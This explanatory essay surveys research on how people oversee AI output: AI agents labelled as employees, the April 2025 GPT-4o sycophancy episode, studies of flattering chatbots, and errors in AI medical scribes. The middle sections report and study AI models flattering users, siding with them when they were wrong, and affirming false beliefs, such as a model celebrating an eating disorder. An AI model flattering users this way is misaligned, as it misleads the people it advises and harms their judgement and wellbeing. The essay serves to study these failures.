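How carefully people check an AI system's work may depend on what their employer calls the system. Some firms give AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager told researchers about an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong at that firm, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

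Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether labelling AI as an employee affects oversight. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. The respondents came from a commercial network of experts, so these percentages may be different for firms in general.

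Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an imaginary finance agent named Heath Ledger. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends which to pay, but a manager must approve any payment. Their experiment examines how well managers in that position check the work.

### Three descriptions of the same drafts

About a week after the survey, in January 2026, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents.

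All the managers reviewed the same drafts, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three descriptions of who wrote them. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had been their direct report for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read the same about a human employee called Alex.

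To measure accuracy, the researchers used a score called F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Suppose that a document has 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, of which eight are real errors. The manager has caught 40% of the errors (the recall), and 67% of the flags are correct (the precision). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50

A manager who flagged everything would have perfect recall but poor precision, and so would not get a high score.

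After the review, managers could ask for someone else to check the documents. Nearly all did when there was no penalty for asking. The researchers then offered the choice again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for further review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers also assigned percentages of responsibility for the documents to themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

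### No average effect, but a difference at some firms

In the full sample, describing the author as an AI employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, paid requests for further review or responsibility. Accuracy averaged 48 out of 100 with the tool label and was an estimated 0.3 points lower with the ALEX-3 label. The margin of error was about plus or minus four points, so the experiment could have missed a small average effect but probably not a large one.

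Most managers in both groups knew who was supposed to have written the draft. Afterwards, 76% of the tool group and about 89% of the ALEX-3 group correctly identified the author. Because some managers got this wrong, the results may understate any effect.

The results were different among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows the average for the tool label at these firms, and the other columns show that average plus the estimated effect of each label.

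| At firms that list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 44 | 37 | 49 |
| Managers who requested further review with tickets at stake | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | 0% |

With the ALEX-3 label, accuracy fell by about 7 points and requests for further review rose by 22 points. Managers assigned about 9 points less responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. The human-employee label caused no comparable drop in accuracy, so supervising an employee does not by itself seem to make managers less careful.

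The claim that the organisation chart matters is supported only if the label has a different effect at these firms than at others. The evidence for such a difference is fairly strong for requests (p < 0.01) and weaker for accuracy (p < 0.05). For responsibility, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, which is a problem for the researchers' explanation because it depends on responsibility.

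The comparison with the human employee is also less conclusive than it looks. Wiles and colleagues test it formally, but they use the same statistical model with a different reference group. The model assumes that working at a firm with listed agents affects reviews of a human's drafts and a tool's drafts equally, so the test produces exactly the same estimates of how the ALEX-3 effect differs between firms and adds no independent evidence.

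### Shifted responsibility or greater trust

In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles argues that managers check ALEX-3's work less carefully because it seems to belong to someone else. She describes the attitude as "it's already not my job". Someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet blames themselves, she says, but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may come to feel that Steve made the mistake. She rejects the more obvious explanation, automation bias, in which managers check less because they trust ALEX-3 more.

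The two explanations lead to different predictions about requests for further review. Greater trust in ALEX-3 should have made a second check seem less necessary, but managers requested second checks more often. They were also no more confident about signing off the documents. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil (2026) describes a later version of the paper that compares this behaviour to hot potato, a game in which players pass an object on before they are caught holding it. Asking for another review leaves a record that the manager did not approve the work alone.

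Skitka's simulator experiments give this account some support, because students who felt the computer aid had taken over responsibility tended to make more errors. But trust may still play a part. According to HCAMag, managers tend to assume that their organisation would not assign them a bad AI employee. This trust in the employer's choice of system could reduce checking even if the manager has no particular faith in the AI.

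The paid choice is also an imperfect measure of passing responsibility on. A request for review was a bet that the manager had missed more than half of the errors. At firms that list agents, managers caught an average of only 37% of the errors even with the tool label, so it was often a good bet. With the ALEX-3 label, managers at these firms made the choice that matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often than with the tool label. They may have known that they had checked badly. But the result doesn't show that they judged their own work better, because so many managers missed most of the errors that anyone who asked for review more often would usually have been right more often.

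Another problem is that managers chose whether to request review and assigned responsibility only after they had finished checking. A manager who felt less responsible may have checked less, as Wiles argues, but one who had checked badly may have blamed ALEX-3 afterwards. An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking half of the managers about responsibility before they start. If their answers predicted how many errors they missed, Wiles's explanation would be much stronger.

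People can also have practical reasons to check less. *Delegation and Verification under AI* mathematically models workers who weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Even without any psychological bias, some of them rationally check less than their employer would want. This can't directly explain the experiment's result, because the rewards were the same for every label. But managers at firms that list AI agents as employees may have learned at work that someone else usually checks an AI employee's drafts, and carried the habit of checking less into the experiment.

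The name and job title invite what Ihde calls an alterity relation, though the managers only read documents and never talked to ALEX-3. The hypothesis about alterity was that people would notice a quasi-other's errors but judge them too kindly. The experiment counted the errors that managers didn't flag, so it can't show whether they missed those errors or noticed them and let them pass. The managers also assigned more responsibility to ALEX-3, which is not obviously kind. This result suggests that alterity could weaken oversight in a different way, by giving the user someone else to hold responsible.

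### What else differs about these firms

The researchers could randomly assign the labels, but not which firms listed AI agents. Firms that list them are larger on average, and more of them are in technology and financial services. Their managers in the survey were more junior and used generative AI more often. Even with the tool label, these managers took less responsibility for the documents (51%, compared with 62% at other firms). Any of these differences might explain why they reacted differently to ALEX-3.

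Wiles and colleagues checked three of the alternative explanations by comparing managers who used AI daily with those who didn't, technology firms with others, and firms above and below 1,000 employees. None of these comparisons reproduced the pattern, so those explanations are less likely. They did not report a similar check for seniority, although 43% of respondents at firms with listed agents were in the most junior of the three ranks, compared with 30% at other firms.

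The survey answers may be unreliable. Managers who said their organisation lists AI agents as employees were more likely than other managers to say that it presents AI as a teammate (51% compared with 24%), but also that it presents AI as a tool (76% compared with 56%) and that it discourages the use of AI (18% compared with 9%). Mixed messages within large firms may well explain this. But some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and if that happened here, the managers who reported listed agents would include some whose firms list none.

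The group was also small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 per label. Large differences arise by chance more often in small groups, and comparing several groups gives researchers more opportunities to find one. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the planned outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, and Heil notes that this was not the main planned comparison between groups.

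The researchers did have a reason to expect a difference here. A manager whose firm has several "AI employees" may think of one as an ordinary colleague, while a manager who has never worked with one may take the term for a marketing phrase. The results for accuracy, requests and responsibility are also consistent with each other, but they come from the same few people, so they are not three separate confirmations.

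The wording of the descriptions makes it harder to say what caused the effect. They said that managers had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had worked for them for six months, and it is reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than a familiar one. Time alone probably isn't the explanation, because the human employee had also been there for six months and managers checked that work at least as well. An experiment could easily give the tool and the AI employee the same history and the same name. A firm introducing agents could also start by listing them on the charts of randomly chosen departments, to test the effect of the chart itself.

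### How the result became "18% fewer errors"

Three of the paper's four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises an article that they and a colleague wrote for *Harvard Business Review*. It describes a study in which more than 1,200 managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee, but doesn't mention that the full sample showed no significant effect or that the fall occurred among managers at firms that list AI agents. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) gives the same figure with the same omissions.

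The results for the full sample are incompatible with an 18% fall. Managers with the tool label caught 41% of the errors, so a fall of that size would be more than 7 percentage points, well outside the margin of error of about four. At firms with listed agents, the share of errors caught started at 37% and fell by about 7 points, or 19%, so BCG's figure probably describes managers at those firms. The March paper's 16% is the fall in F1, and Heil gives 17% for the later version. These small differences matter much less than telling readers which managers the figure describes.

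Some accounts also present correlations from the survey as effects of the label. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that participants in the AI employee group were more worried about AI replacing them, but the experiment found no such effect. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate worried more about their jobs, but those firms may have given them other reasons to worry. Krass, however, notes that the overall differences were not statistically significant.

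### Second reviewers and named owners

Managers who miss more errors but request more reviews do not necessarily let more errors through. The experiment ended before any further review took place, so the effect on the finished documents is unknown. As an illustration, suppose that a second reviewer catches 40% of whatever the manager missed. At firms with listed agents, the share of errors caught with each label would be

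AI tool: 0.37 + 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.63 = 0.50

AI employee: 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.50

The extra reviews would make up for the weaker checking, but they would take up a colleague's time. If the second reviewer caught only 20% of the remaining errors, the totals would be 43% and 40%. That lower catch rate may be more realistic if the colleague also feels that the work belongs to someone else. In Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors.

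Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work. They also want firms to set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, so that a request for further review doesn't replace careful checking. Both precautions are sensible, but the experiment did not test them. Managers in the ALEX-3 group already knew that they supervised it, yet those at firms with listed agents still assigned it about a quarter of the responsibility. Firms would therefore have to spell out an owner's duties, beyond showing the reporting line on a chart.

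SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) objects that a named owner may take the blame for a system they did not design, can't fully inspect and have little power to stop. The title is anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase for the way people absorb the blame when an automated system fails. Whether the objection applies depends on what the owner can do. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a qualitative study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, found that clinicians kept the final decision and that overriding the AI was a normal part of the job. In the management cases, the organisation expected people to follow the AI's output and justify any departure from it. A person who owns an agent under those conditions has a reason to look for errors, but also a reason not to challenge output they only suspect is wrong.

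## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025: judging an assistant one talks to

Unlike the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts, people who ask a chatbot for advice talk to it, and over weeks of use they form an idea of what it is like. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days users complained that it flattered them. The fault was sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The speed of the complaints makes the episode look like a success for oversight by ordinary people, but experiments on flattery that does not arrive suddenly are less encouraging.

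### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), adds that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

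Part of training a chatbot is scoring its replies and adjusting the model to produce more like those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before release gave conflicting results. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers, who spend long sessions talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures, which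 it later called the wrong decision.

Users noticed that ChatGPT "weirdly agreed" with them on all kinds of prompts, as MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* puts it, even when some pushback was due. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the release began, and the complete one after about five. Users could complain or write their own instructions, but only OpenAI could bring the old model back.

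### Why users noticed

The most likely explanation is that the change was sudden. Regular users remembered how ChatGPT had answered them the week before. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users learned of it from the replies. A single reply calling a business idea brilliant might have seemed reasonable, because some business ideas are. Users recognized the flattery by comparing the repeated praise with the model's earlier replies.

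Suddenness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the people in OpenAI's trial met the same sudden change, and the figures suggested that they liked it. The trial recorded ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage, none of which let people report that the assistant had become servile. The trial was also small, whereas the released model was available to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and they could show each other its replies. If one in a thousand of them objected, that would be half a million people. The outcry therefore shows that some users noticed the change, but is very weak evidence of what share did.

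Some of the people who exposed the fault were looking for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and received them. This user knew what a good answer would be and could see at once that the model hadn't given one, but a person who really had the illness might have welcomed the reply.

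### Flattery without a sudden change

The April update made an existing tendency worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. One was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update. Reddit's verdicts can be wrong, but it is hard to believe that they were wrong half of the time.

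Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. The flattering replies were based on GPT-4o's answers. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or critical version of GPT-4o for eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored than the criticised group, on scales from 1 to 7.

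| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

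In the live chat, the flattered participants rated their adviser's competence 0.43 points higher and its moral character 0.45 points higher, on scales from 0 to 7. They also rated its replies higher for quality and were more willing to use it again. These differences are modest, but they all favour the adviser that made people less willing to apologise.

The live chat compared the flattering model only with a relentless critic, which weakens both results. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. No group talked to a balanced adviser, so some of the difference in trust may only be dislike of the critic. Nobody checked the facts of these real conflicts either, so some of the flattered participants were presumably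 in the right. The experiment shows that the model's stance changed people's opinions, but not how often it moved them away from the truth. The imagined disputes are better evidence of that because outsiders had at least judged them.

Participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, people who had talked to the critical model mentioned objectivity about as often, yet both models had been instructed to take a side. Each participant had talked to only one model, in a single conversation, and so had no earlier behaviour to compare it with, whereas ChatGPT's regular users in April had months of it.

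In the second experiment, flattery had more effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. Seeing an adviser as objective may therefore also make people more susceptible to flattery. However, participants formed that opinion after reading the reply, and they may well have considered the adviser objective because it had just persuaded them.

### From "is it true?" to "does it mean well?"

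Someone taking advice from a friend wants to know whether the advice is right, but also whether the friend is sincere and has their interests at heart. If the friend seems sincere and well-meaning, checking the advice can seem unnecessary. An alterity relation adds this question about sincerity and goodwill, which does not arise when someone reads a thermometer. The trust scale that Cheng and colleagues used measures whether people see the adviser as capable and dependable, and also whether they think it "is genuine" and "has goodwill". People who complained about GPT-4o used the same vocabulary. The forum post called the flattery manipulation, and OpenAI called the replies "disingenuous".

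A human friend's sincerity is useful evidence that their advice is good, because a friend who means well will usually try to find out the truth and say it. A language model can sound equally sincere whether it is right or wrong. Users who judge its replies by their sincerity may therefore notice obvious flattery, as they did in April, but accept the same bad advice in plainer words.

Personal advice makes this worse because it contains few facts to check. Suppose a woman leaves an old friend off a guest list and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. It replies that she was entitled to protect her evening. The reply is kind and may be true, but she can't look it up anywhere. It also doesn't mention how the friend might feel on seeing the photographs, so she has to think of that herself. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider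 their perspective.

The experiments only partly support the hypothesis that people go easy on a quasi-other they have come to like. If liking were responsible, a warm, human-like reply should have swayed people more than a neutral, machine-like one, but in the first experiment it did not. In the second, the half of participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more, rating its moral character about a point higher, but it influenced their view of the dispute no more than the same text labelled as an AI's. Reminding people that they are dealing with an AI therefore seems unlikely to protect them from flattery.

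The agreement itself swayed people. The hypothesis could still be right, because even the machine-like reply addressed the reader as "you" and judged their behaviour, which may be enough to make it a quasi-other. Testing this would require a group that received the same verdict in a less conversational form, such as a score on a questionnaire.

### Models trained to be warm

A friendly tone can also matter by changing what the model says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions with known answers.

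The warm models' error rates were higher on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original error rates were between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

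The gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. It narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model, which would be surprising if the models were simply returning compliments.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on curt, neutral versions of the same replies. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except for one of the smallest. A developer who ran only standard tests of these abilities could easily have missed the problem, much as OpenAI's tests did not detect the sycophancy in its update.

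Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone made no difference to people's judgement of the dispute when the content of a reply stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made their replies less accurate. Instructing three of the models to be warm, instead of training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The harm from warmth may therefore come more from added errors than from users being less vigilant. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether people catch those errors, and newer models with more elaborate training may not show the same trade-off.

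### Favourable ratings for false beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot use outside the laboratory. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

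Severe cases were rare. The potential for seriously distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. In the cases involving beliefs, Claude more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought than invented facts, which it seldom did. These beliefs were typically about what was going on in someone else's mind. In the worst conversations, Claude agreed that technical glitches and chance events were evidence of a plot against the user. Some of these users sensibly asked "am I crazy?", but they asked the system that had been agreeing with them.

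Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written for them. Users in the main sample who regretted sending such messages wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

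Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite the study as showing that people rate such conversations favourably, and argue that satisfying interactions can weaken the scepticism that oversight requires. The study's ratings were not all favourable, however, because users disliked the conversations in which they had discovered the harm.

This difference between beliefs and actions is partly a result of the method. The classifier often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who regrets a conversation is unlikely to approve of it. It often recognised a distorted belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from a satisfied user. The classifier also had no independent information about the user's life. Its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a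 scale with only four levels, from none to severe. The finding is still plausible, because people can't mark a conversation down for a false belief they still hold.

OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings like these to train the flattering GPT-4o, so users' misjudgements became part of the next version's training. Sharma and colleagues checked whether a model that scores replies for training would correct for this. On 360 prompts written to provoke the three problems, a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did little to encourage or discourage the harmful answers.

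### How a sense of character can help

People may have good reason to keep thinking of a chatbot as having a character. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) object that research on anthropomorphism dwells on its risks and neglects its benefits. They argue that human-like features let people deal with a system in familiar terms, and that designers should adjust those features to match what the system can do, so that users form suitable expectations of it.

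The April episode suggests that seeing an assistant as a character can help people oversee it. Sycophancy is a pattern across many replies, and people are used to recognising such patterns as character traits. Anyone can write "It has started sucking up to me", and that is an accurate bug report. A user who thought of ChatGPT strictly as a text generator would have had to compare dozens of outputs to say the same thing. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, aptly called the fault a "bug in ChatGPT's personality". OpenAI's expert testers also felt that something was wrong with the model's manner, though the problem did not show up in the company's numbers. OpenAI has since promised to give such impressions more weight and to let them block a release.

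A user's sense of an assistant's character can reveal that the assistant has changed, but one that has always been flattering will seem to be behaving normally, because the user has nothing to compare it with. Users can get round this by creating a comparison. The woman with the guest list could open a new conversation, describe the dispute as if she were the friend, and ask the same question. If the chatbot tells each woman that she was right, that is evidence that it sides with whoever is asking, which she could not have learned from its tone alone. This method takes only a few minutes, but none of these experiments tested it, and it would fail if she described the friend's side unfairly.

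### Attachment

Sharma and colleagues analysed 4,150 conversations in which users showed moderate or severe emotional attachment to Claude. These users most often treated it as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner. Some kept "memory files" to preserve its identity between conversations, and were distressed by limits on how long they could talk.

In the main sample, risky conversations showed signs of actual harm more often the more attached users were to Claude or the more they treated it as an authority. Of the four factors Sharma and colleagues examined, these two were the most strongly associated with harm. The hypothesis about alterity would predict this, but attachment may not be the cause, since people in a crisis may both become attached more easily and be easier to mislead.

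Attachment probably helps with some steps of oversight and hinders others. A person who talks to an assistant every evening is well placed to notice that its manner has changed, but may not want the change reversed if the new manner is more affectionate. That person also has more to lose than other users if the company withdraws the model. OpenAI reversed its update within five days, before many people could have grown used to it. A company that discovered the same fault after a year would have to take away an assistant that some users had come to rely on, and those users might be the ones the assistant had misled most.

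## Ambient scribes: AI that writes the medical record during a consultation

An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. Nobody in the consulting room talks to the scribe. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and signs it. The note then joins the patient's medical record, where other clinicians may rely on it for years.

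Transcription errors can be easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The review *For the record* points out that drafting is riskier because it requires judgement about what matters and what to leave out. A bad omission can be harder to notice because it doesn't produce a strange word.

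In Ihde's terms, the scribe is in the background during the visit and becomes something to read afterwards, so the clinician has no text to check until the conversation is over.

### Checking a note from memory

Suppose a patient says that her chest feels tight on the stairs and that she has no allergies. The AI's draft note leaves out the tightness and adds an allergy to penicillin. A doctor reading the note may recognise the allergy as wrong, but nothing in it will remind them of the chest tightness. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, notes that a clinician would need to remember everything from a 15-minute visit while seeing 20 more patients that day.

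Some products also supply the transcript, but reading it takes time. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) notes that checking for omissions brings back part of the paperwork that scribes are meant to remove.

Remembering a consultation well might even make a clinician more likely to miss an omission. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a consultation in which the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note contained the resulting advice but no diagnosis. A clinician who remembers the diagnosis could easily supply it while reading and not notice that it is missing, which would leave the next doctor to open the record without it.

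Forgetting is only part of the difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI models that had the full transcript while checking notes, so they didn't have to remember anything. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. A checker can look up a specific false statement in the transcript, but has to search the whole conversation for an omission. Making a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission.

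A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't rely on memory to catch an interpreter's mistake in the note, because the doctor would remember the same mistaken version. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, including eight of the ten made in interpreting the patient's words. The other carried 12, including all ten of those.

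### What audits of the notes found

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. The 31 volunteer doctors used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts containing it | Drafts where it risked serious harm | Example |
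|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 | A CT scan that the doctor had discussed |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | Advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave |
| Wrongly included or misattributed speech | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | A spouse's anxiety medication, listed as the patient's |

Omissions were the most common error, but the doctors rated a larger share of the inventions as dangerous (22%, compared with 11% of omissions). The true number of omissions was probably higher, because the doctors rated their own visits, typically about four hours later, and could report an omission only if they remembered what had been left out.

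Fox and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing notes with transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products, which produced 565 notes. They used one AI model to identify possible errors, then two models from different companies to try to refute each one that seemed important. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Several notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In another consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. That patient had chest pain, so the error could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin, a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack.

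Only 23% of the errors in this audit were omissions, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier ones. This may not mean that the scribes were any better at including what mattered. The checking models were told to reject any proposed error they could defensibly reject, and it is easier to argue that a missing fact was unimportant than that an invented one was. They upheld 6.1% of the proposed omissions and 24.6% of the proposed inventions. When Fox and colleagues had one of the models recheck a sample of 115 notes by the standard an ordinary reader would apply before signing them, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A supplier's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the checkers were willing to count as an error.

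Rates can also have different denominators. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. According to Fox and colleagues, the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, while the invention rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. If the transcripts were longer than the notes, as seems likely, omissions outnumbered inventions by more than these percentages suggest.

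Omissions are probably the most common type of error in these notes. The evidence that clinicians miss omissions more often than other types of error is much weaker.

### What clinicians change and what they sign

In the Davis pilot, the scribe's supplier had editing data for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed by individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

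These numbers are weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked. The doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful doctor could leave many notes alone. A doctor who rewrites half of a note may only be fixing its style. Surveys are also limited, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation.

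Researchers have to compare the draft with the signed version to learn which errors reviewers miss. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that did this for discharge documents, which a model drafted from the records and not from a conversation. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts and removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, but they corrected only six of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

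Both kinds of error were visible on the page. An unsupported addition may stand out because the reader wasn't expecting anything there. A wrong expansion appears where the right one should be, and usually sounds medical enough to be accepted. Visible errors can therefore survive review, as omissions do, when they are plausible. The trial's reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be serious, and there were only 22 errors of each kind.

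For illustration, these rates can be applied to the Davis pilot, where 19 of the 356 rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm. At that rate, about 400 of the full 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error. About 70 of these errors would have remained in signed notes if doctors corrected them as often as the emergency clinicians removed unsupported additions, and about 290 if they corrected them only as often as those clinicians fixed wrong abbreviations. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and neither correction rate was measured on omissions. Fox and colleagues, whose audit ended before any clinician signed a note, say the obvious next step is to study what reviewers catch.

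### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The patient's question is in writing, so the doctor doesn't have to rely on memory. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafted replies to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

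On average, the 20 doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. For each draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

One error was a misspelled drug name and another was outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts each missed an emergency. In one, a parent described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Five of the 20 doctors caught this error, which required making the diagnosis themselves while reading a calm reply based on a different one.

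Having the original message available did not prevent the doctors' mistakes. Their opinions of the drafts were no better guide to safety than programmers' confidence in faulty code, since 90% trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. The researchers suggest that a run of good drafts may have made the doctors less careful. That is plausible, but all 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes unaided. They also knew that no real child was waiting for an answer, which may have affected how carefully they checked the drafts.

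### Time saved and attention to the patient

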